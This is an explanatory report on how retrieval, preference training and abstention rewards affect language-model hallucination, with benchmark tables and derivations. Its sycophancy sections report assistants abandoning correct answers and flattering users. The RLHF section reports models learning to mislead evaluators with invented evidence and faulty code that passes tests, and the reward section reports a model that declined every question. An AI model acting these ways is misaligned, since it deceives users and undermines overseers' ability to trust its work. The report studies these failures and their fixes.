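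A model should follow a retrieved document that is more current than its training data, such as one about who governs Peru, but not one that is wrong, such as a misprint about the Eiffel Tower. A developer can instruct the model to use only the supplied documents, which improves groundedness but makes the model repeat their errors. Fan and colleagues add that tests of whether a model keeps to its documents partly measure how well it follows instructions, and so may not isolate its tendency to hallucinate. When sources disagree about a date, an answer that gives both dates with their sources would be more useful than one that silently chooses between them.

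Partial knowledge seems to be especially risky. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves some traces in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile, whereas an invented title leaves none. They could not inspect the training data, but their explanation fits the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. Retrieval might create the same problem, because a search result with only a title and a summary could make a model more willing to fill in the details.

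Self-RAG is a training method meant to make the model rely on the retrieved passages. The model learns to output special marks as it writes, which indicate whether it needs a search, whether a passage is relevant, and whether the passage supports the new sentence fully, partly or not at all. The system drafts a continuation for each of several passages and uses the marks to choose among the drafts. Developers can also reward faithful use of evidence during reinforcement learning.

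The weakness of Self-RAG is that the same network writes each sentence and marks whether the retrieved passage supports it. If a strong association in its weights leads the model to misstate a passage, the same association may lead it to mark the misstatement as supported. The marks are also based only on the retrieved passage, so a sentence can be marked as supported even if the next page of the document qualifies or contradicts it.

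### A real source that does not support the claim

Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation is accurate, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time. A reader who only checks that the link works would not notice the error.

HalluHard measures how often this happens. It has 950 seed questions: 250 on law, 250 on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier test of commercial legal research tools. Half of the papers behind the research questions have between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half have more than 1,000. Each seed question starts a three-turn conversation in which another language model writes the two follow-up questions. Every question comes with an instruction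 to support factual claims with in-text citations.

An automated judge then extracts individual claims from the answers and checks whether each claim's cited source exists as described and supports everything the claim attributes to it. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For code, the judge assesses the whole answer, checking for packages that don't exist, faulty installation commands and calls to invented functions.

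To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 seed questions from each of the three text domains and sampled five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 per domain. They used all 200 programming questions, which gave 600 answers. The table shows the hallucination rates, in per cent, for the two models they tested both without and with search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
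| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 60.0 → 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

The average mixes units, because the coding figure is a share of answers and the others are shares of claims. The figures measure groundedness, not factuality, so a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited paper doesn't support it. The questions are also much harder than those in ordinary use, so the average doesn't imply that a third of a chatbot's everyday claims are hallucinations.

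These models came out in late 2025, and newer ones may do better. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes the same 950 questions across the same four domains, so the question set appears unchanged since the paper.

### Invented references and unsupported content

Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was faulty on the research questions. Subtracting that share from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source for something it does not support:

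| System | Faulty reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search removed most of the faulty references for both models. This is expected, since a system that has just received a link to a paper can cite that paper instead of inventing one. The judge rejected invented references, but also ambiguous ones and ones with small mistakes. In one case it rejected a citation of a real article because it gave the last page as 644 instead of 645.

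With search, the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims that misrepresented a real source hardly changed. That slightly understates the benefit of search, because more of the references were now real. Among claims with a sound reference, the share that the source did not support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

Part of the difference between the models may come from the kinds of sources they use. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited far more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, whose full text is often in a PDF. Encyclopedia articles are easier to open and summarise correctly. Opus 4.5's lower rate therefore does not prove that it would represent a technical paper more accurately than GPT-5.2 if both read the full text.

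### Where search did not help

On legal questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a slightly higher rate with search than without it, 35.6% against 33.5%. With at most 1,500 claims in each condition, chance could easily produce a difference of two points, so the result is better read as no measurable benefit from search than as harm. Changing how much the model reasoned before answering made a larger difference. Without search, its rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

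Opus 4.5's rate on coding also rose with search, from 25.7% to 29.0%. Most of the increase came from Elixir, a less common programming language, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. The rate on R did not change. But GPT-5.2 Thinking's coding rate halved with search, so web pages evidently can help with such questions. Fan and colleagues do not explain why only one of the models benefited.

Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine also tended to rise over the three turns of a conversation. A model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it can treat a false reference in its first answer as evidence for its third. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning later repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect references, and Opus 4.5 without search repeated 10 of its 256.

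Most of the incorrect references did not recur, however, so repetition alone cannot explain the rise. The follow-up questions may have required more obscure details. The trend was the opposite in coding, where Fan and colleagues noticed that conversations often began with a request for a whole program and narrowed to a single function.

### Checking each claim against the full source

The most direct way to fix unsupported claims is to open the cited source and check the claims against it. SAFE, an older automated checker, relied on the short extracts shown in search results. In one case, it rejected a correct claim about a physics review because the extracts did not mention the relevant particle decays. HalluHard's judge retrieved the full text and found the discussion of those decays.

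For each claim, the judge can search up to five times. In each round it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF, and it stops early once it has enough evidence. Software then splits the texts into blocks and uses vector search to select the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5-mini compares the claim with those blocks. If the comparison is inconclusive, a model that can run its own web searches takes over.

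Fan and colleagues tested the judge on ten answers to research questions. Two postgraduate students extracted about 120 claims from these answers. The table shows how often each checker agreed with the students' final labels, and how often the students agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Reference exists as cited | Source supports claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
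| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge leads the OpenAI model on support by three points, or about four claims, so the ranking is uncertain. In a further check of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content decisions. The annotator was reviewing the judge's existing verdicts, which may have raised the agreement.

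Many of the disagreements concerned how much a claim may add to its source. The judge rejected a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because it included sample classroom questions that are not in the book. The students accepted the claim as a fair application of her ideas. The judge was too lenient when it accepted a claim about a trademark case over the name "Fish-Fri". The claim presented the court's reasoning about one misspelt name as a general rule about puns, and the annotator could not find that rule in the opinion.

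A developer could use such a judge to remove unsupported claims before the user sees them. If 30 of 100 claims are unsupported and the judge is right 88% of the time on supported and unsupported claims alike, it removes about 26 of the 30 unsupported claims and about 8 of the 70 supported ones. Of the 65 or so claims that remain, between 5% and 6% are unsupported, compared with 30% before. The improvement would be smaller if the judge tends to miss the same errors that the writing model makes.

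The checker is also a retrieval system and can fail in the same ways. If its vector search misses the paragraph that supports a claim, it may reject a correct claim. In the legal sample, it rejected a real appeals court decision because it could not confirm the page numbers online, although the annotator found the citation correct.

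## Fine-tuning on human preferences

Retrieval does not stop a model from guessing when the documents don't settle a question. Preference training can discourage such guesses, but it can also reward confident errors and flattery when the people comparing answers prefer them.

### How RLHF works

Most modern assistants are trained with some version of the process that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a variant of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three steps of this process.

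The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers through the same next-token training as in pretraining.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 paired comparisons. OpenAI used the comparisons to train the reward model, a language model altered to output a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

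P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

For each comparison, the loss is −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer). Training lowers this loss by raising the reward for answers that raters preferred and lowering it for answers they rejected.

Suppose a user asks for a birthday that the model doesn't know. Answer A states "10 September", which is wrong, and answer B admits to being unsure. The formula doesn't use the real birthday. If raters' judgments give A one reward point more than B, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%.

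In the third step, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the average of

r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the model assigned to it after the first step. The second term penalises drift from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model could move towards odd texts that the reward model scores too highly. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

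The penalty also determines how strongly training amplifies the raters' preference. If A and B were the only possible answers, the best policy under this formula would multiply the odds of A by e^(1/β). Suppose the starting model gives the wrong date 20% of the time. The trained model would give it 65% of the time with β at 0.5, and 97% with β at 0.2. Training can therefore make the model almost always give an answer that 73% of raters prefer.

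Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. At the best policy, an answer's reward equals β × log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) plus a constant that depends only on the question. The constant cancels when two rewards are subtracted, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on human comparisons between answers, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. It is simpler to run than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, but it learns from the same human judgments, including their mistakes.

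### What InstructGPT gained

In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. They also checked answers for groundedness in tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text. The hallucination rate on these tasks was 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3.

The gain in factuality is harder to judge. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. They report in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they call the improvements "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" if uncertain, InstructGPT was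 better than GPT-3 at avoiding confident falsehoods.

These comparisons use the original GPT-3 as the baseline, so they measure the combined effect of demonstrations and preferences. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness during training and reversed the order only for the final evaluations.

### Overconfidence

OpenAI's 2023 report found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, and the formula for the third step suggests one reason. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the reward model scores the first answer one point higher. With β at 0.5, training raises the first answer's probability to 92%. If the reward model's scores are unrelated to which answer is true, the first answer will still be right only 60% of the time.

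Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured a related change in 13 versions of openly available models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each option. Post-training made the log-odds gap between a model's answer and the runner-up two to twenty times as large. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the post-trained models typically gave their answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets, but by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA.

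Yao and colleagues could also test the intermediate training stages for two model families. The lead had already grown after supervised fine-tuning and grew again after DPO, so preference training was only part of the cause. Whatever the cause, a rule such as "abstain below 80% confidence" helps little if the model gives nearly every answer a probability of 95%.

### Demonstrations of unfamiliar facts

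Demonstrations can also encourage guessing. Suppose a contractor who knows *The Rockford Files* correctly answers the question about the harmonica with "Tommy Morgan". If the model did not learn this in pretraining, the example trains it to state a name it has no basis for.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this effect with questions that models had to answer without documents, varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. Stopping training early should limit this increase, because the model learns most of the unfamiliar examples late.

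Later work has examined why fine-tuning on new knowledge causes hallucinations. According to the review in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), one study found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions in the same way as the unfamiliar examples in its training data. Another found that newly learned names become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. For example, a model that learned the name Tommy Morgan from a question about one theme song might give it for others. Retrieval avoids this problem because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

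### Sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a term that also covers agreeing with a user who is wrong.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. On 98% of questions, Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake it had not made. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. In another test, an assistant could correctly name John Donne as the author of "Song" but discussed it as a poem by Sylvia Plath after the user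 attributed it to her.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train assistants, to see whether raters had encouraged models to agree with users. They used GPT-4 to label the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Raters favoured truthful answers, and agreement with the user's beliefs was also among the best predictors of their choices. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

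A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

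Sharma and colleagues then instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used the reward model to select the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. A scorer that always ranked truthful answers above sycophantic ones would have reduced this to about 25%. For roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, then, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one. The test is deliberately severe, since developers don't normally instruct a model to be sycophantic.

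### How much preference training adds

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. The grader was applied to three preference datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

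The more agreeable answer won 10.6 percentage points more often than it lost in HH-RLHF, 8.6 points more often in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points more often in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, however, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured disagreement.

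Optimisation could amplify even a weak preference for agreeable answers. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won 35.5% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, and the rest were ties. A reward model that learned only this preference would score agreeable answers about 0.35 points higher. With β at 0.1, the best policy would multiply their odds by about 35. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification and proposes a correction to training that prevents any increase in agreement with the user's stance while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

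Direct measurements suggest a smaller effect in practice. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The table shows their sycophancy scores in per cent. "Rebuttals" measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. "Opinions" measures agreement with the user's views (50% is neutral), and "social" measures behaviour such as excessive validation when people ask for advice.

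| Test | Model | Pretrained | After demonstrations | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
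| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the opinion and social tests, demonstrations usually raised it much more. Preference training may still be partly responsible for those increases, because many of the demonstrations were written by other companies' models that had themselves been through it. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. The models tested are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

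Yao and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. If the prompt already contains someone's claim about the answer, even pretrained models shift towards it, and they shift further when the claim comes from a professor than from a stranger described as unreliable. Abandoning an answer when the user objects seems to come from post-training. When the user merely doubted a correct answer, pretrained models abandoned at most 20% of answers in nearly every confidence group. Post-trained models abandoned more than half of their least confident answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones.

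The two tests used different rebuttals, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the pretrained models' high rebuttal scores in the table. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalated to arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues used one objection with no reasons. Both found the behaviour already present after training on demonstrations. In Yao and colleagues' test, DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, so the effect depends on the developer's data and methods.

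Some sycophancy arises only when people use the finished model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models when they placed a matching user profile directly before the question.

### Answers that only look right

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they miss the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes such errors harder to notice. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and experienced programmers had ten minutes to test it.

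RLHF raised the evaluators' approval in all three set-ups but hardly improved correctness. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

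In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The reward model never received the story, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. In 86% to 88% of cases, the software also cut the story too short for the language model to work out the answer, so the model could learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to be right.

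They repeated the training with Chatbot Arena preferences, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and correctness no longer fell as reward increased. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two set-ups. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they doubt this explains most of that result.

In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend the design by arguing that many companies also shorten long texts, and that withholding the story simulates raters who have no time to read it. This fairly describes some rating work, but it narrows the conclusion. The story experiments show what can happen when the scorer cannot check the answer and the model often cannot find it, not that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

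An answer can also create a false impression using only true statements, which is called paltering. For example, a broker might mention a fund's best year and leave out its losses. A claim-level hallucination rate would miss this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) counts paltering among four forms of indifference to truth, along with empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. Its main test contains 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant. RLHF significantly increased indifference to truth, and prompting models to reason step by step led to more empty rhetoric and paltering.

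### What raters can check

Defenders of preference training can reply that the method works as intended and that the problem is what raters can check. The repeated story experiment supports this, since accuracy rose by 23 points when the reward model and the language model had the full text. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the scorer was a reward model, so the result does not show how much people would improve with better information.

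Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers could not use the internet or any other means to check facts. Systems such as WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite make checking easier by showing raters quoted passages next to the answer. Other proposals give raters a critique written by a second model, a debate between two models, automatically generated tests, or a task split into smaller parts. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had tried few of these methods on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

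Preference ratings depend on raters' instructions as well as their information. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model scored, the model selected fewer sycophantic answers, although it had no new facts. A similar effect may explain the differences between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, since Arena voters choose the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values.

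The problem remains when a model replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an automated judge, whose grading rules either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they were likely to favour agreement. Training that emphasised these values led to inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often than training that played them down. With randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

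When the correct answer is known, a developer can reward correctness without asking people for preferences. Wen and colleagues did this as a check on their experiment, and the model became more accurate. When it was wrong, it misled evaluators far less often than the models trained on imitations of human judgment.

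## Rewards for correct answers and for admitting ignorance

Developers can also train a model with rewards that depend on whether its answers are true. They then have to decide how to score "I don't know" relative to a wrong answer.

### Preference pairs ranked by fact-checking

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) kept the paired comparisons of preference training but replaced the human raters with a program. The model wrote several biographies of the same person, and the program split each one into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The biography with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred answer in each pair, and the researchers then trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The trained model's factual error rate was 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions than that of Llama-2-chat, a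 model of the same size that Meta had trained with RLHF.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version without reference texts. The program turned each claim into a question, asked the model that question many times, and scored the claim by how consistently the model gave the same answer. This method is cheaper and works for subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, but it gives a high score to any misconception that the model repeats every time.

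*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the problem to ordinary post-training. Demonstrations can contain facts that are new to the model, and reward models often give higher scores to long, detailed answers, which leave more room for error. For questions of fact, Lin and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers as demonstrations and supplemented the usual preference pairs with pairs ranked by factuality. The resulting model was more factual and followed instructions about as well as before.

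A score based on the share of supported claims favours short answers. A biography with three claims, all supported, scores higher than one with ten claims of which eight are supported, although the longer one contains more true information. The score also doesn't settle how a model should handle a question with a single answer, such as a date of birth, so a developer needs to set a penalty for wrong answers.

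### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

p > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of L = 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With L = 3, the threshold rises to 75%, and the same answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. An answer with an 80% chance is still worth giving, because its expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets L at zero, which lowers the threshold to zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score.

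The penalty L should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a nurse looking up a dose would want L to be far above 3.

The rule gives the right decision when p is known, but a model has to estimate p. The rewards below differ mainly in how they train the model to make that estimate.

### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with L = 1, so a correct answer scored +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For comparison, it also trained the same models with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

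They train the model with GRPO, in which it writes a group of responses to the same question. Training then makes a response more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. Suppose a model that has never learned who played the harmonica on *The Rockford Files* writes two responses, an invented name and "I don't know". Under the binary reward both earn −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-valued reward the average is −0.5, and training makes "I don't know" more probable. If the other response had correctly named Tommy Morgan, the average would have been +0.5 and training would have made "I don't know" less probable. In larger groups, abstaining earns more than the average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which gives the same 50% threshold.

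The table gives percentages averaged over four sets of factual questions. The declined share is 100 minus the correct and wrong shares.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
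| Qwen2.5 7B, binary reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-valued reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents, before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents, binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents, three-valued reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention. Without documents, Llama's correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points, but its wrong answers rose by 10.2. The three-valued reward cut its wrong answers by more than half, but left its accuracy about one point below the untrained model's and almost six points below that of the model trained with the binary reward. With a penalty of L for each wrong answer, the model scores 31.0 − 20.5L with the three-valued reward and 36.7 − 63.3L with the binary reward, so the three-valued reward gives the better model whenever L is above about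 0.13.

Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an older method that teaches a model to abstain by example. They had the model attempt each training question 256 times. If every attempt failed, they made "I don't know" the answer for the model to imitate. Without documents, this reduced Qwen's wrong answers to 11.3%, but its correct answers fell to 9.8%, about half the rate it achieved with the three-valued reward.

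Even with the three-valued reward, the models did not always follow the rule. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, Llama without documents answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% wrongly. Only about a third of its answers were right, and answering is worthwhile only above 50%, so it would have scored higher by declining every question.

### How much to reward an abstention

A developer can also keep the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and change the reward for abstaining, r. Answering has an expected score of 2p − 1, so the threshold for answering becomes (1 + r)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied r for two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance examinations, each with four possible answers and an "I don't know" option. The results give the percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers, in that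 order.

| r | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The top row, where neither model ever abstained, matches what the rule predicts. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so when r is −0.5, even a blind guess scores as well on average as abstaining.

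Granite, by contrast, declined every question. It would have gained little by answering as selectively as it did with r at 0, which would have scored 15 − 6 + 0.3 × 78, or about 32 points per 100 questions, against 30 for declining them all. Qwen could answer more questions correctly, and could earn about 50 points by answering those on which it was more confident. The same reward can therefore make one model careful but make another useless by leading it to decline everything. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is too large to be chance.

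### Rewards for stated confidence

Training with a fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model, although its users may need different ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give its answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, so that users can set their own thresholds. Their method, called RLCR, uses the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer with 90% confidence costs 0.81, but one with 10% confidence costs only 0.01.

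If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The bracket is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The bracket then equals p(1 − p), which leaves an expected reward of p². That reward grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Without the c at the start of the formula, a model could get the top score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

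Damani and colleagues report that RLCR matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and made the models much better calibrated, including on types of question not in the training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. A lawyer using a model trained with RLCR could hide every answer below 95% confidence, while a quiz player could read them all. Both would still depend on the stated confidence being right for their kind of question.

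### Selecting answers with a separate model

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B. They set the threshold τ directly, with rewards of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score for answering is p − τ. This is the same rule on a different scale, and a threshold of 85% corresponds to an L of about 5.7.

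For their baseline, a simple filter, they asked the original model whether its proposed answer was true, compared the probabilities of "True" and "False", and used 500 calibration questions to convert the result into a probability that the answer was right. For the selector, they added trainable weights to a copy of the model and trained it on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. The selector received only the question and the proposed answer, without documents or the correct answer.

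On the TriviaQA question set, the filter released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. For every 1,000 questions, the selector gave about 264 correct answers and the filter about 156, while each gave roughly 45 wrong answers. These figures combine thresholds of 65% and 85%.

Terven and colleagues trained the answering model with four variants of reinforcement learning, and none produced a consistent gain. Their finding doesn't contradict the TruthRL results, because they used only 504 questions for each run and a stricter grader that required an exact match with a listed answer.

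The selector did less well on NQ-Open, which consists of questions from Google users. It beat the filter but scored below a system that never answers. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated it only on TriviaQA, and its estimates apparently did not transfer to NQ-Open. A developer who tests a selector on one kind of question can't assume that its threshold will work on another.

The selector's success on TriviaQA suggests that a model has information about its own reliability that it doesn't fully use. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report related evidence in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, which examines the internals of ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions they asked had no definitive answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Just before the model produced its first token, they compared its scores for the most likely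 token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an abstention.

This difference correctly ranked pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question 81% of the time on average. Yet the models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small group of components, typically about 5% of the network. Components in earlier layers strengthen the preference for answering, and later ones weaken it, often by too little. A small classifier that used these components' activity decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did, and wrongly withheld 2.5 times fewer answers. Recognising an unanswerable question is a different task from recognising a gap in one's own knowledge, so the result may not extend to questions about obscure birthdays.

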